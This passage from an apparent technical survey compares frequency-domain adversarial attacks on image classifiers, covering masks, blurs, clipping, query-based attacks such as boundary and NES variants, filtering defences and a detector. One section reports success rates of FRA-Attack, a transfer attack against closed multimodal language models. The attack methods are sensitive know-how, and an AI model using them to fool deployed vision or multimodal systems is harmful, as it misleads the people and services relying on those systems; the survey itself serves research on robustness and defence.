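A blur has much the same effect as a mask, but with a gradual cutoff. For example, we can blur the four-pixel gradient by replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, repeating the end pixels where a neighbour is missing. This gives (2, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5). The blur multiplies the four DCT coefficients by 1, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.15, whereas the mask multiplied them by 1, 1, 0 and 0. All four blurred values are positive, as they were after masking, so a sign step would be the same in both cases.

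Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, arrived at blurring without starting from frequency. They wanted a perturbation that would still work if the image shifted by a few pixels, so they set out to maximise a weighted sum of the losses on shifted copies. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, that takes 441 gradients per step. Dong and colleagues assumed that small shifts hardly change the gradient, apart from moving it. The sum then becomes an average of shifted copies of a single gradient, which is a blur:

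$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(K * \nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here K is the table of weights and ∗ denotes convolution, the sliding weighted average that a blur computes. One of their choices for K is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel keeps about 95% of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels, 41% of one that repeats every 4.7 pixels, and about 1% of one that alternates at every pixel. The sign comes after the blur, so it can put sharp edges back, as in DCT-PGD.

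Shrinking the perturbation and then enlarging it also removes fine detail. When shrunk to n pixels wide, it cannot hold a wave shorter than two pixels, which becomes 2d/n pixels when the perturbation is enlarged to its full width of d. Sharma and colleagues tried both substitutes, using a Gaussian blur and bilinear resizing, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of nearby ones. Neither gives a sharp cutoff. Enlarging by interpolation leaves slight creases, and careless shrinking can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one.

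A "smooth" perturbation is not necessarily low-frequency. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) also filters the gradient before the step, but its filter adapts to the original photograph. The perturbation is smooth where the photograph is smooth but can change abruptly at an edge, so it may contain high frequencies that a fixed mask would remove.

### Choosing the cutoff

Wave k completes k half-cycles across an image d pixels wide, so it repeats every 2d/k pixels. A mask with cutoff n keeps the n lowest frequencies along each side, or n² coefficients out of d². Its shortest wave along a row or column is therefore about 2d/n pixels long. Sharma and colleagues used four cutoffs on images 299 pixels square:

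| Cutoff n | Coefficients kept | Shortest wave |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 73.3% | 2.3 pixels |
| 128 | 18.3% | 4.7 pixels |
| 64 | 4.6% | 9.3 pixels |
| 32 | 1.1% | 18.7 pixels |

Halving the cutoff doubles the shortest allowed wavelength but keeps only a quarter as many coefficients. A cutoff of 128 discards more than four fifths of the coefficients but still allows ripples less than five pixels long. Diagonal ripples can be as short as about 3.3 pixels, because the corner of a square mask combines the highest allowed frequency in both directions. Wani and colleagues use a circular mask on Fourier coefficients, which sets the same limit in every direction.

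The same cutoff n keeps a larger share of the frequencies in a smaller image. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a cutoff of 32 removes nothing. Some papers avoid this by giving the cutoff as a fraction of the width. GSBA$^K$ keeps the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each side, which is 6.25% of the coefficients, and its shortest wave is eight pixels long. Guo and colleagues tried fractions from 1/4 down to 1/32, and at 1/32 the shortest wave is 64 pixels long. Maiya and colleagues divide the spectrum into 64 bands and call roughly the lower half low. A perturbation that counts as low-frequency in one paper could easily fall outside the mask in another.

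*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the labels the target model returns. It confines its starting perturbations to the coarse part of a wavelet transform, which is built from short, localised waves, instead of using a cosine cutoff.

### Clipping undoes the mask

Whether a frequency mask conflicts with the perturbation budget depends on how the attack enforces the budget. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) gives the standard rules. Under a Euclidean budget, the attack multiplies the whole perturbation by one number, so frequency coefficients that the mask set to zero stay at zero. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack clips each pixel separately, which flattens the peaks of a smooth wave and introduces higher frequencies.

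Kouni and colleagues object that the usual budgets do not fit the geometry of the transform. The orthonormal DCT preserves Euclidean length, so for that transform the objection applies only to the ℓ∞ budget.

The four-pixel row shows the conflict. Suppose the budget is 1 and the attack takes a raw step of size 1 along the masked gradient. The last column gives the rise in a linear loss with the original gradient (3, −1, 2, 0).

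| Treatment | Perturbation | Squared length in removed waves | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (over budget) | 1.75, 1.31, 0.69, 0.25 | 0% | 5.32 |
| Clip | 1, 1, 0.69, 0.25 | 1.9% | 3.38 |
| Clip, then mask (over budget) | 1.11, 0.89, 0.58, 0.36 | 0% | 3.60 |
| Rescale | 1, 0.75, 0.39, 0.14 | 0% | 3.04 |
| Alternate clipping and masking | 1, 0.82, 0.57, 0.39 | 0% | 3.31 |

Clipping puts some high frequency back, and masking again pushes the first pixel 11% over the budget. The overshoot can be larger, as when masking (1, 1, 1, −1), which is exactly at the budget limit, gives a first pixel of 1.35. Masking can exceed the budget because it replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the original pixels, and some of the weights are negative.

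Gaussian blur and bilinear enlargement both use only positive weights that add up to one, so neither can increase the largest pixel change. An attacker can therefore clip first and blur or enlarge afterwards without exceeding ε, although the frequency cutoff is less exact.

With a hard mask, the simplest remedy is to rescale the whole perturbation, dividing it by the factor by which its largest pixel exceeds the limit. This satisfies both the pixel limit and the frequency limit, but a single large pixel causes all the others to shrink. If the loss is linear, repeating the raw step does not help, because each step adds more of the same pattern and rescaling returns it to the same size, so the attack stays at 3.04 however long it runs.

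Alternating takes more computation, but in this example each round cuts the overshoot by about two thirds. The process converges to a perturbation that satisfies both limits, though not necessarily the one closest to the starting point. Here the closest is (1, 0.84, 0.61, 0.45). *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a milder case, in which an attack enforces a Euclidean budget and then the valid pixel range. One pass through both always gives an allowed image, but generally not the closest one. With a hard mask and an ℓ∞ budget, one pass may not satisfy both limits.

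Published attacks handle the conflict in different ways, and some leave it unresolved. Maiya and colleagues state that their Euclidean perturbations are strictly confined to the chosen frequencies but their ℓ∞ ones are not, because they kept the sign function so that the method would work with AutoAttack. Wani and colleagues clip last, so their perturbations stay within the budget but can leave the band. They probably leave it only slightly, since plots of the finished perturbations still show clearly separate bands. Sharma and colleagues mask last, which keeps the perturbation in the band, but they specify no step to bring the result back within ε. The order of operations therefore matters when comparing success rates at a stated budget.

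Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019) point out in *SmoothFool* that ordinary clipping to the valid pixel range makes a smooth perturbation less smooth, especially around edges and fine texture in the photograph. This happens even under a Euclidean budget. Their alternative, SmoothClip, marks the out-of-range pixels, blurs the marks with the attack's own low-pass filter and subtracts a multiple of the result, repeating until every pixel is valid. The correction is smooth because the blur spreads it to neighbouring pixels.

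### What the restriction costs

For the four-pixel row with a budget of 1, the best unrestricted perturbation moves every pixel in the direction of its slope, which raises the linear loss by 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. A smooth perturbation is a flat shift of size a plus a tilt of height b, and it stays within the budget as long as |a| + |b| ≤ 1. It raises the loss by 4a + 1.76b, so the best smooth perturbation uses the whole budget on the flat shift. That perturbation is (1, 1, 1, 1), and it raises the loss by 4.

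Because the mask kept 38% of the squared length, the largest possible rise under a Euclidean budget would fall to 62% of its unrestricted value (the square root of 0.38). A smooth perturbation would need to be 1.6 times as long to have the same effect. Dabouei and colleagues observed this problem in real networks, whose gradients contain so much high-frequency content that the smooth perturbations often grew beyond the valid pixel range.

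Even when the loss is not linear, a frequency mask can lower the highest white-box loss an attack can reach, but it can never raise it. This holds for any model, image or choice of frequencies, because an unrestricted attacker can also use every masked perturbation within the budget. If a low-frequency attack does better in an experiment at the same budget, its advantage must come from something other than a higher attainable loss.

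Restricting an attack to low frequencies may help when the search is imperfect. PGD with few steps may stop well short of the best unrestricted perturbation and do better in a smaller space. The mask could also help when queries are limited because it leaves fewer directions to test, although any mask of the same size would reduce the number equally. Sharma and colleagues compared four kinds of mask to separate the effect of having fewer directions from the effect of using low frequencies. In a transfer attack, a perturbation that works less well on the attacker's own model may still work better on the target.

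A defence can also change which attack is stronger. Suppose a defender filters every input to keep only the two smoothest waves, and the slopes of the loss with respect to the filtered input are still (3, −1, 2, 0). The filter shrinks the best unrestricted perturbation, (1, −1, 1, 0), to about (0.32, 0.28, 0.22, 0.18), which raises the loss by only 1.13. The flat shift passes through unchanged and still raises it by 4. But an attacker who knows about the filter can compute the gradient through it and also reach 4 without a mask.

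## The case that low frequencies make attacks stronger

A frequency mask cannot raise the highest loss that a white-box attack can reach, so the argument for low frequencies has to be that the mask lowers this maximum only slightly and makes effective perturbations much easier to find. Guo and colleagues made this argument in 2018, and query attacks still rely on it.

### Why smooth perturbations might be easier to find

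In photographs, low frequencies carry most of the content that identifies an object, while high frequencies often carry noise. Guo and colleagues thought it plausible that convolutional networks, which process images with small learned filters, learn to respond especially to low-frequency patterns because those patterns distinguish the classes. If so, a low-frequency perturbation would act directly on the features that a network uses to tell a dog from a cat.

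If so, a random smooth perturbation should cause an error more often than a random perturbation of the same length drawn from all frequencies, which is what they meant by a higher density of adversarial directions. They tested this on 1,000 images with ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, drawing noise of a fixed Euclidean length from the lowest fraction r of the frequencies along each side. The success rate was lowest for noise from the full range (r = 1) and highest at about r = 1/8, which keeps one coefficient in 64 and allows no wave along a row or column shorter than 16 pixels.

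Having fewer directions to draw from does not explain this result. Suppose the loss is linear. Compared with noise of the same length from all frequencies, noise from one band typically changes the loss more by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{the band's share of the squared gradient}}{\text{the band's share of the coefficients}}}$$

If the gradient had equal strength at every frequency, a band with 1/64 of the coefficients would hold 1/64 of the squared gradient, and the factor would be 1. Noise confined to a smaller space aligns better with the part of the gradient in that space, but the space also contains less of the gradient, and the two effects cancel. So the density claim means that low frequencies hold a much larger share of the squared gradient than of the coefficients.

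### What an optimised attack gives up

Guo and colleagues then measured how much the restriction hinders a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and confined it to low frequencies. The table gives the average squared change per pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1, and its square root in grey levels.

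| Fraction r | Values to choose | Mean squared change | Typical change, grey levels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all frequencies) | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 1.3 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 2.1 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 3.2 | 56.0% |

At r = 1/8 the attack still fooled the model on every image, with a mean squared change 2.5 times as large. It began to fail at 1/16, where the model still classified 4.5% of images correctly, and at 1/32 that rose to 44%. The average perturbation at 1/32 is no larger than at 1/16, probably because the average covers only successful attacks, which would be on the easier images.

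If the loss were linear and the gradient equally strong at every frequency, cutting the coefficients to 1/64 would have made the squared change 64 times as large, rather than the observed 2.5 times. A factor of 2.5 implies that this band holds about 40% of the squared gradient. By the formula above, random noise confined to the band should then have about five times its usual effect. Real networks are not linear, so these are rough estimates, but they make this table the best evidence for the density claim.

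### The boundary attack with smooth noise

The boundary attack sees only the labels that the target model returns. It starts from random noise that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original photograph with a ten-step binary search, stopping while the label is still wrong. It then repeats the following iteration:

1. Draw random noise, scale it and add it to the current image.
2. Pull the result back to its previous distance from the photograph, so that the noise changes the direction of the perturbation but not its length.
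3. Query the model. If the label is now correct, discard the noise and draw again.
4. Take a small step towards the photograph and query again, keeping the new image only if the label is still wrong.

Each successful iteration shortens the perturbation. But a step towards the photograph also brings the image closer to being classified correctly, so the noise must first move it far enough away from the correct class. Guo and colleagues drew this noise only from low-frequency coefficients. If smooth noise affects the loss more, the attack discards fewer proposals and can take longer steps.

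They counted the attack as successful once the mean squared change fell below 0.001, or a typical change of about eight grey levels. On ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Part of this reduction is unrelated to frequency. In the low-frequency version, they fixed the noise step size, which let them skip one of the two queries in each iteration. Counted in iterations, the median fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.6. They report no run of the original attack with the same shortcut, so it is unclear how much of the remaining reduction comes from smooth noise making the shortcut possible.

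They also modified an attack based on natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates the gradient by adding many random patterns to the image and averaging them, weighted by the loss each produces. With smooth patterns, the median number of queries for a targeted attack fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. This version used r = 1/2, which still allows patterns that repeat every four pixels, so it is a much weaker test of the claim than the Carlini-Wagner table.

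The best width for the band depends on the number of queries available. *SurFree* (2020), another attack that uses only labels, also produced smaller perturbations within the first thousand queries when confined to low frequencies, but keeping 25% of the frequency range always gave larger perturbations than keeping 50%. The paper's explanation is that a smaller space speeds up the search but contains worse solutions. Among Guo and colleagues' narrower bands, however, the wider ones improved quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while the narrower ones improved more slowly but eventually reached small perturbations. They chose the band for each image by running several in parallel and dropping the least successful.

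### JPEG compression and reduced bit depth

Some defences clean up an image before it reaches the model. Guo and colleagues tested two of these, JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction to 3 bits per colour value, which leaves eight brightness levels. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency version brought the average squared change to the image down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without using knowledge of the defence.

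JPEG removes fine detail, so we would expect this from smooth perturbations even if networks weren't especially sensitive to them. The bit-depth result is harder to explain that way, because rounding treats each pixel separately and doesn't filter by frequency. One possible reason is that a smooth change can push a whole patch of similar pixels across a rounding threshold together, whereas pixel noise pushes them in different directions.

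### PPBA and compressed sensing

*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (PPBA), from 2020, justifies the low-frequency search with compressed sensing, a theory about recovering a signal from far fewer measurements than it has values. Recovery is possible if the signal is sparse, meaning that a few coefficients in a suitable transform describe nearly all of it. PPBA assumes that some successful perturbation is sparse in the DCT and that its large coefficients are at low frequencies. A short list of numbers z should then be enough to describe it:

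$$\delta = A_m z$$

Here Aₘ contains the m smoothest columns of the inverse DCT matrix. The attack searches over z, which has 1,500 entries for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3.

PPBA relies less on compressed sensing theory than the term suggests. Compressed sensing starts from measurements of an existing signal and is most useful when nobody knows in advance which coefficients are large. PPBA has no such measurements and assumes which coefficients matter. It therefore searches a low-frequency subspace, much as the earlier attacks do.

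The search is a random walk. At each step, each number in z goes up by 0.01, goes down by 0.01 or stays the same, and the attack keeps the step only if the loss moves in the attacker's favour. It also records how often each of the three choices has helped for each number, and makes the more successful choices more often.

The most informative experiment tested existing attacks with the low-frequency projection and with a random projection. Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries per image and a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of at most 5. Bandits, the second method in the table, reuses information from earlier steps to estimate gradients.

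| Success rate | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, all pixels | 52.0% | 60.7% | 26.1% |
| NES, random projection | 50.7% | 59.0% | 25.1% |
| NES, low-frequency projection | 79.2% | 78.3% | 48.7% |
| Bandits, all pixels | 54.1% | 62.9% | 34.0% |
| Bandits, 50 × 50 pixel grid | 74.7% | 78.6% | 55.9% |
| Bandits, low-frequency projection | 78.3% | 79.5% | 56.8% |

The random projection gave no benefit, as the formula predicts for a subspace that contains no more than its proportional share of the gradient. The low-frequency projection raised the success rate of NES by 18 to 27 points and cut its average queries on ResNet-50 from 1,521 to 1,125, including images on which the attack failed. A coarse pixel grid did almost as well, presumably because it also rules out fine detail. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) made a similar comparison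 on ResNet-50 and also found that low-frequency waves clearly beat random vectors in a subspace of nearly the same size.

The full PPBA attack used up to 24% fewer queries than SimBA-DCT, the strongest earlier method in its tests. But SimBA-DCT also searches over cosine waves, so the reduction mostly comes from PPBA's better random walk. On ResNet-50, PPBA succeeded slightly less often than SimBA-DCT (84.8% versus 87.0%).

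As supporting evidence, PPBA reports a white-box test with repeated sign steps, in which projecting onto low frequencies roughly halved the average length of the perturbation on ResNet-50, from 4.03 to 2.06. The paper calls this consistent with Guo and colleagues, but their Carlini-Wagner perturbations grew when restricted to low frequencies. The shorter perturbations in PPBA's test were also available to the unrestricted attack, which missed them because sign steps don't minimize total length.

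### Recent tests with added noise

By 2020 some papers were treating the density claim as established. *QEBA* describes the low-frequency subspace as holding most of an image's critical information, including the gradient, and high frequencies as mostly noise. In 2025, *GSBA$^K$* drew its queries from that subspace, citing both Guo and colleagues and *QEBA*.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested sensitivity more directly. It describes splitting each of 1,000 ImageNet images into blocks, such as 8 × 8 pixels, adding noise to one DCT coefficient in every block and measuring the loss. The loss fell unevenly as the frequency increased on an ordinary ResNet-50, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) and an adversarially trained network.

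The attack takes its starting direction from noise whose strength at each frequency follows that of the photograph, so most of the noise is at low frequencies. On ResNet-50, before any optimisation, the attack had to change pixels by an average of 20 grey levels in this direction to change the label, compared with 93 for Gaussian noise.

However, a change that is low-frequency within each block can still contain high frequencies across the image. Changing the flat wave independently in each block produces a mosaic of squares with sharp edges, and the attack sharpens these edges further by taking the sign. The paper cites networks' vulnerability to block artefacts as a reason for choosing this transform. It also links sensitivity to the frequencies in photographs, but for ResNet-50 the correlation is strong only in the two colour channels. It is just 0.03 in the brightness channel, to which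 the models are generally most sensitive.

### Smoother perturbations from robust face models

In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop face-recognition systems from matching photographs that people post online. The perturbation had to transfer to unknown models and survive JPEG compression, which websites usually apply to uploads.

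Zhang and colleagues changed the model used to compute the perturbation instead of masking the perturbation itself. They trained one ImageNet classifier normally and another adversarially, with perturbations of up to four grey levels, and compared the frequencies in attacks on each. Attacks on the adversarially trained model contained more low-frequency energy. They therefore trained a face model adversarially and computed their perturbations on it.

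On a standard set of face pairs, with a budget of 16 grey levels, using the adversarially trained source model raised the success rate of the paper's strongest transfer attack on all nine target models. On one of them, the rate rose from 33.3% to 59.1%. With a budget of eight levels, the same change lowered the success rate on eight of the nine. Any advantage from the smoother perturbations therefore depended on the larger budget.

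Their best method combined two adversarially trained source models, one of them trained with a smaller budget to contribute middle frequencies. Against one target, it succeeded on 96.9% of pairs without compression and 95.9% after JPEG compression at quality 50, compared with 77.1% and 76.0% for the low-frequency source alone. Part of this gain may come from using two models, which often helps transfer.

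They also tested a mask that removed only roughly the highest fifth of the frequencies from a one-step attack on ImageNet. The mask made the attack stronger when the target model received compressed images, but weaker when the images were uncompressed. This supports the claim that low frequencies help attacks survive JPEG compression, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that they make attacks more effective in general.

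### Transfer to closed multimodal models

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May 2026) introduces FRA-Attack, which uses frequency-domain regularization to attack commercial language models that accept images. It is a transfer attack that uses three public image encoders to make one photograph resemble another, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack succeeds if the target model describes the altered photograph much as it describes the other one.

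The method uses frequency in two places, and they point in opposite directions. A filter weakens the high frequencies in the pixel gradient, on the theory that these reflect quirks of the public encoders. A separate term in the loss matches the *high*-frequency parts of the encoders' patch features, the lists of numbers that describe each small square of the image. "Frequency" there refers to how quickly the features vary from one patch to the next, so the term does not ask for fine detail in the pixels. Removing each part in turn gave these success rates:

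| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Without the feature term | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

The filter improved the attack on two of the three models and slightly weakened it on Gemini. Its effect also depends on its strength, which is set by the exponent p in the weights (1 − d)ᵖ. The best setting, p = 1.5, keeps about 35% of a coefficient halfway up the frequency range. In a smaller test on six models, it raised the average success rate from 62.8% with no filter to 69.0%. At p = 3, which keeps only 12.5% at the halfway point, the rate fell to 53.5%. This drop suggests that the attack does not rely on low frequencies alone.

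The ablation also has no version that weakens low frequencies, so we can't tell from it which part of the spectrum made the difference. Tests with defences don't settle this either. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the attack succeeded on 82% of 100 image pairs without a defence and on 80% after JPEG compression at quality 75, but on only 29% after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of half a pixel. A blur that light keeps about 95% of the amplitude of a wave nine pixels long, so much of the attack's effect must have depended on finer detail. Some of that detail probably returned when the attack took the sign of its filtered gradient. FRA-Attack supports a mild preference for low frequencies in the gradient when the aim is transfer, but not confining the perturbation to them.

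### What the view predicts

If low frequencies make attacks stronger, an attack limited to a low band should beat one limited to a middle or high band with the same budget and number of coefficients. The random projections tested in 2020 rule out dimension as the whole explanation, but they mix all frequencies, so they cannot show how the bands rank. Sharma and colleagues compared low, middle and high bands with equal numbers of coefficients.

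Low-frequency attacks should also be stronger against undefended models, because the argument is based on what networks learn from photographs. If they are stronger only when a defence removes fine detail, the simpler explanation is that the defence also removes high-frequency perturbations.

Networks trained on similar photographs should share a sensitivity to smooth patterns, so lowering the frequency cutoff should make attacks transfer better between them until too few waves remain. If an attacker computes a perturbation without restricting its frequencies, it should keep most of its effect when the high frequencies are filtered out and lose most of it when the low frequencies are.

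## The case that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency

When an attacker uses a model's gradients without a frequency mask, the resulting perturbation usually looks like fine static. Many researchers take this as evidence that attacks exploit classifiers' reliance on fine detail that people ignore, and that a defender can therefore weaken most attacks by filtering out that detail.

### Why unrestricted attacks look like fine noise

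The attack itself partly explains why the perturbations are mainly high-frequency. A sign step moves almost every pixel up or down by the same amount, and the ℓ∞ limit is the same for jagged and smooth patterns. If the signs of neighbouring pixels were independent, the perturbation would on average have the same energy (squared length) at every frequency. Such a flat spectrum is already mostly high-frequency, because the lower half of the frequencies along each axis accounts for only a quarter of the coefficients, leaving three quarters of the energy at higher frequencies.

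Measurements differ on whether adversarial perturbations concentrate on high frequencies. Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*, found that the energy of PGD perturbations was nearly uniform across frequencies, while photographs had most of their energy at low frequencies. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that common attacks concentrate on high frequencies, though their spectra differ considerably. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, compared attacked images with the originals and found that changes in each wave's amplitude (its strength) and phase (its position) tend to grow with frequency. A perturbation with uniform energy across frequencies would still produce some of the phase result, because the high-frequency waves in photographs are weak and the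 same addition shifts a weak wave further than a strong one.

The network's design also matters. Most image classifiers are convolutional, and their kernels, the small filters they slide across the image, often cover only 3 × 3 pixels. A kernel this small must respond to a wide band of frequencies. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju et al., 2020) argues that this biases training towards high-frequency features, and that attacks are biased towards high frequencies as a result.

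To test this, they hid an artificial signal for each class in one frequency band of every CIFAR-10 image and checked which networks learned to use it. All of them could use a low-frequency signal. With a high-frequency signal, a deep linear network with small sliding kernels reached 98.5% accuracy, while one with kernels as wide as the image reached 41.0%. A network with small kernels that differed across the image reached only 54.7%, so small kernel size alone was not enough to produce the higher accuracy.

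PGD perturbations against vision transformers contained more low-frequency energy than those against a convolutional network of similar accuracy, but the transformers were about as easy to attack overall. Architecture seems to affect which frequencies an attack uses more than whether the attack works.

### Fine detail that people ignore

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a smooth part and a fine part. In eight examples they selected, a classifier correctly labelled both the full image and the fine part alone, which people can barely make out. It mislabelled the smooth part, which looks almost identical to the original. They suggest that fine detail correlates with the labels across the whole dataset, so a network that uses it is learning something real about the data and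 not just memorising noise.

Accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict. Suppose a model classifies a photograph correctly only when the fine detail is present. Removing that detail changes the model's answer but not a person's, so the model cannot be robust on that image if the perturbation budget is large enough to remove it.

The eight examples don't show how common this is. In a broader test, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained one network on only the smooth parts of images and another on only the fine parts, then tested both on complete images. With the same cutoff as in the examples, the network trained on smooth parts reached 75.2% accuracy and the one trained on fine parts reached 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes. This probably understates the value of fine detail, because the second network had never seen the strong low frequencies in a complete image. Still, the result is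 hard to reconcile with the idea that networks rely mainly on fine detail.

They also noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother kernels in the first layer, which should make them less sensitive to fine detail. So they smoothed the kernels of finished networks, adding to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours, and attacked them with PGD:

| Network | No attack | ε ≈ 8/255 | ε ≈ 23/255 |
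|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

At the smaller budget, smoothing the ordinary network's kernels raised adversarial accuracy by about 8 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 22 points. Adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy by 40 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 15. So although robust networks may well have smooth kernels, smoothing does little to improve robustness.

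### Filters and band-limited networks

If adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency, removing high frequencies from the input should defend against them. Zhang, Jung and Liang filter each image before it reaches the classifier. Their filter applies a Fourier transform, sets every coefficient outside a central low-frequency square to zero and transforms back. Keeping the lower half of the frequencies along each axis removes three quarters of a perturbation whose energy is spread evenly across frequencies, but hardly changes most photographs.

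They entered the defence in a 2019 Alibaba contest that used product photographs in 110 classes. A defence scored zero for each image it misclassified and otherwise scored the average size of the perturbation it had withstood. The score was 2.0 with no defence, 10.0 with adversarial training, 15.0 with the filter and 19.1 with both. A combination of models with different cutoffs scored 19.8 and finished fifth, while the winner scored 20.1. However, the contest used only black-box attacks, so no attacker computed gradients through the filter.

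In *Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic, Paparrizos and colleagues (2019) built networks whose convolutional layers discard a fixed share of the highest frequencies during both training and inference. Discarding half of the coefficients lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 93.69% to 92.32%, and discarding 85% lowered it to 85.4%.

The band-limited networks were more robust to random noise than the full network. They also outperformed it in about 70% of cases against a black-box attack that adds uniform noise, and in about 99% against attacks that alter individual pixels. But they were not robust to white-box attacks such as Carlini-Wagner. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that band-limited layers still return proper gradients, which an attacker can use to find perturbations that the layers let through.

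### The mimetic detector

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, tries to detect fine noise instead of removing it. The detector converts the image to greyscale and computes one number:

$$T(x) = \frac{(Gu)^{\top} P\,(Gu)}{\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}^2}$$

Here u is the image with a border of repeated edge pixels, G measures how steeply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and P is a set of weights. T is therefore the total squared slope divided by the total squared brightness. "Mimetic" means that G is a discrete gradient designed to preserve properties of the continuous one. The detector flags an image if T exceeds a threshold set using clean images, and it works without access to the classifier.

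Corbino tested it on a single photograph of peppers, with attacks on the classifier SqueezeNet at ε = 16/255. FGSM changed the label from "bell pepper" to "doormat", and 20 steps of PGD changed it to "maraca". Corbino also added a smooth wave to the photograph that repeats only twice in each direction and has the same maximum pixel change. The table gives T for the least and most accurate versions of G.

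| Input | T, order 2 | Relative to clean | T, order 8 | Relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0229 | 1 | 0.0263 | 1 |
| FGSM | 0.0937 | 4.09 | 0.133 | 5.05 |
| PGD | 0.0445 | 1.94 | 0.0587 | 2.23 |
| Smooth wave | 0.0228 | 0.99 | 0.0261 | 0.99 |

PGD is the stronger attack but left the smaller trace, because it does not push every pixel to the limit of the budget. The smooth wave left almost none. If G subtracted neighbouring pixels, random changes of ±ε would add about 4ε² per pixel to the numerator, while this wave would add only about 0.0015ε². Corbino used the wave as a control and did not design it to fool the classifier, so it isn't a successful evasion, but an attack that smooth would be just as hard for the detector to pick up.

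Corbino acknowledges that an attacker who minimises T while fooling the classifier could bring T close to its clean value, but would succeed less often or need a larger budget. A single photograph is also not enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, which could be high for pictures of gravel or foliage, where brightness changes steeply almost everywhere.

### Attacks that target fine detail

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, attack object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. NumbOD is a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. It selects the detector's best boxes for each object and minimises a loss with three parts. The first pulls the boxes towards the top left corner of the image, and the second raises the score for "background" while lowering the score for the true label. The third concerns frequency:

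$$\mathcal{J}_{fa} = d\big(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)\big) - d\big(\psi(x), \psi(x+\delta)\big)$$

The functions φ and ψ use a wavelet transform to extract the coarse part of the image and its finest detail, and d measures how much each has changed. Minimising this term keeps the coarse part stable and pushes the perturbation into the fine detail.

Zhou and colleagues measured mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses, misplaces or mislabels objects. On the COCO dataset, nine detectors scored between 47.6% and 60.8% without an attack and between 0.3% and 5.5% under NumbOD. One of them, Faster R-CNN, scored 0.38% under NumbOD, 3.96% under PGD and 17.81% under FGSM.

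Those gaps don't isolate the effect of frequency, because NumbOD also targets the boxes directly. Removing any part of the loss weakened the attack, so the frequency term seems to help, but Zhou and colleagues did not try a version that favours coarse changes. They tested the attack against brightness changes, spatter, pruning, fine-tuning and adversarial training. None of these filters out fine detail, although the attack should be especially vulnerable to such filtering.

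Despite the name of their Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack (*LFAA*), Wang, Shi and Wang (2023) also start from the idea that models are sensitive to high frequencies. They first replaced the fine detail in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the fine detail from a picture of a bull mastiff. Five classifiers misclassified between 21.4% and 41.5% of the resulting images, but labelled at most 6.1% of them as bull mastiffs. The mastiff detail therefore rarely determined the label, and some of the errors may have come simply from the loss of the original detail.

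LFAA trains a generator network G to produce a pattern for a chosen target label c, and adds the pattern to a blurred copy of the photograph:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(G(x,c) + K * x\big)$$

The name refers to the blurred copy, K ∗ x. Before clipping, the total change to the photograph is G(x, c) − (x − K ∗ x). The attack therefore removes the photograph's fine detail and adds a pattern that may contain any frequency, so the change is not constrained to low frequencies.

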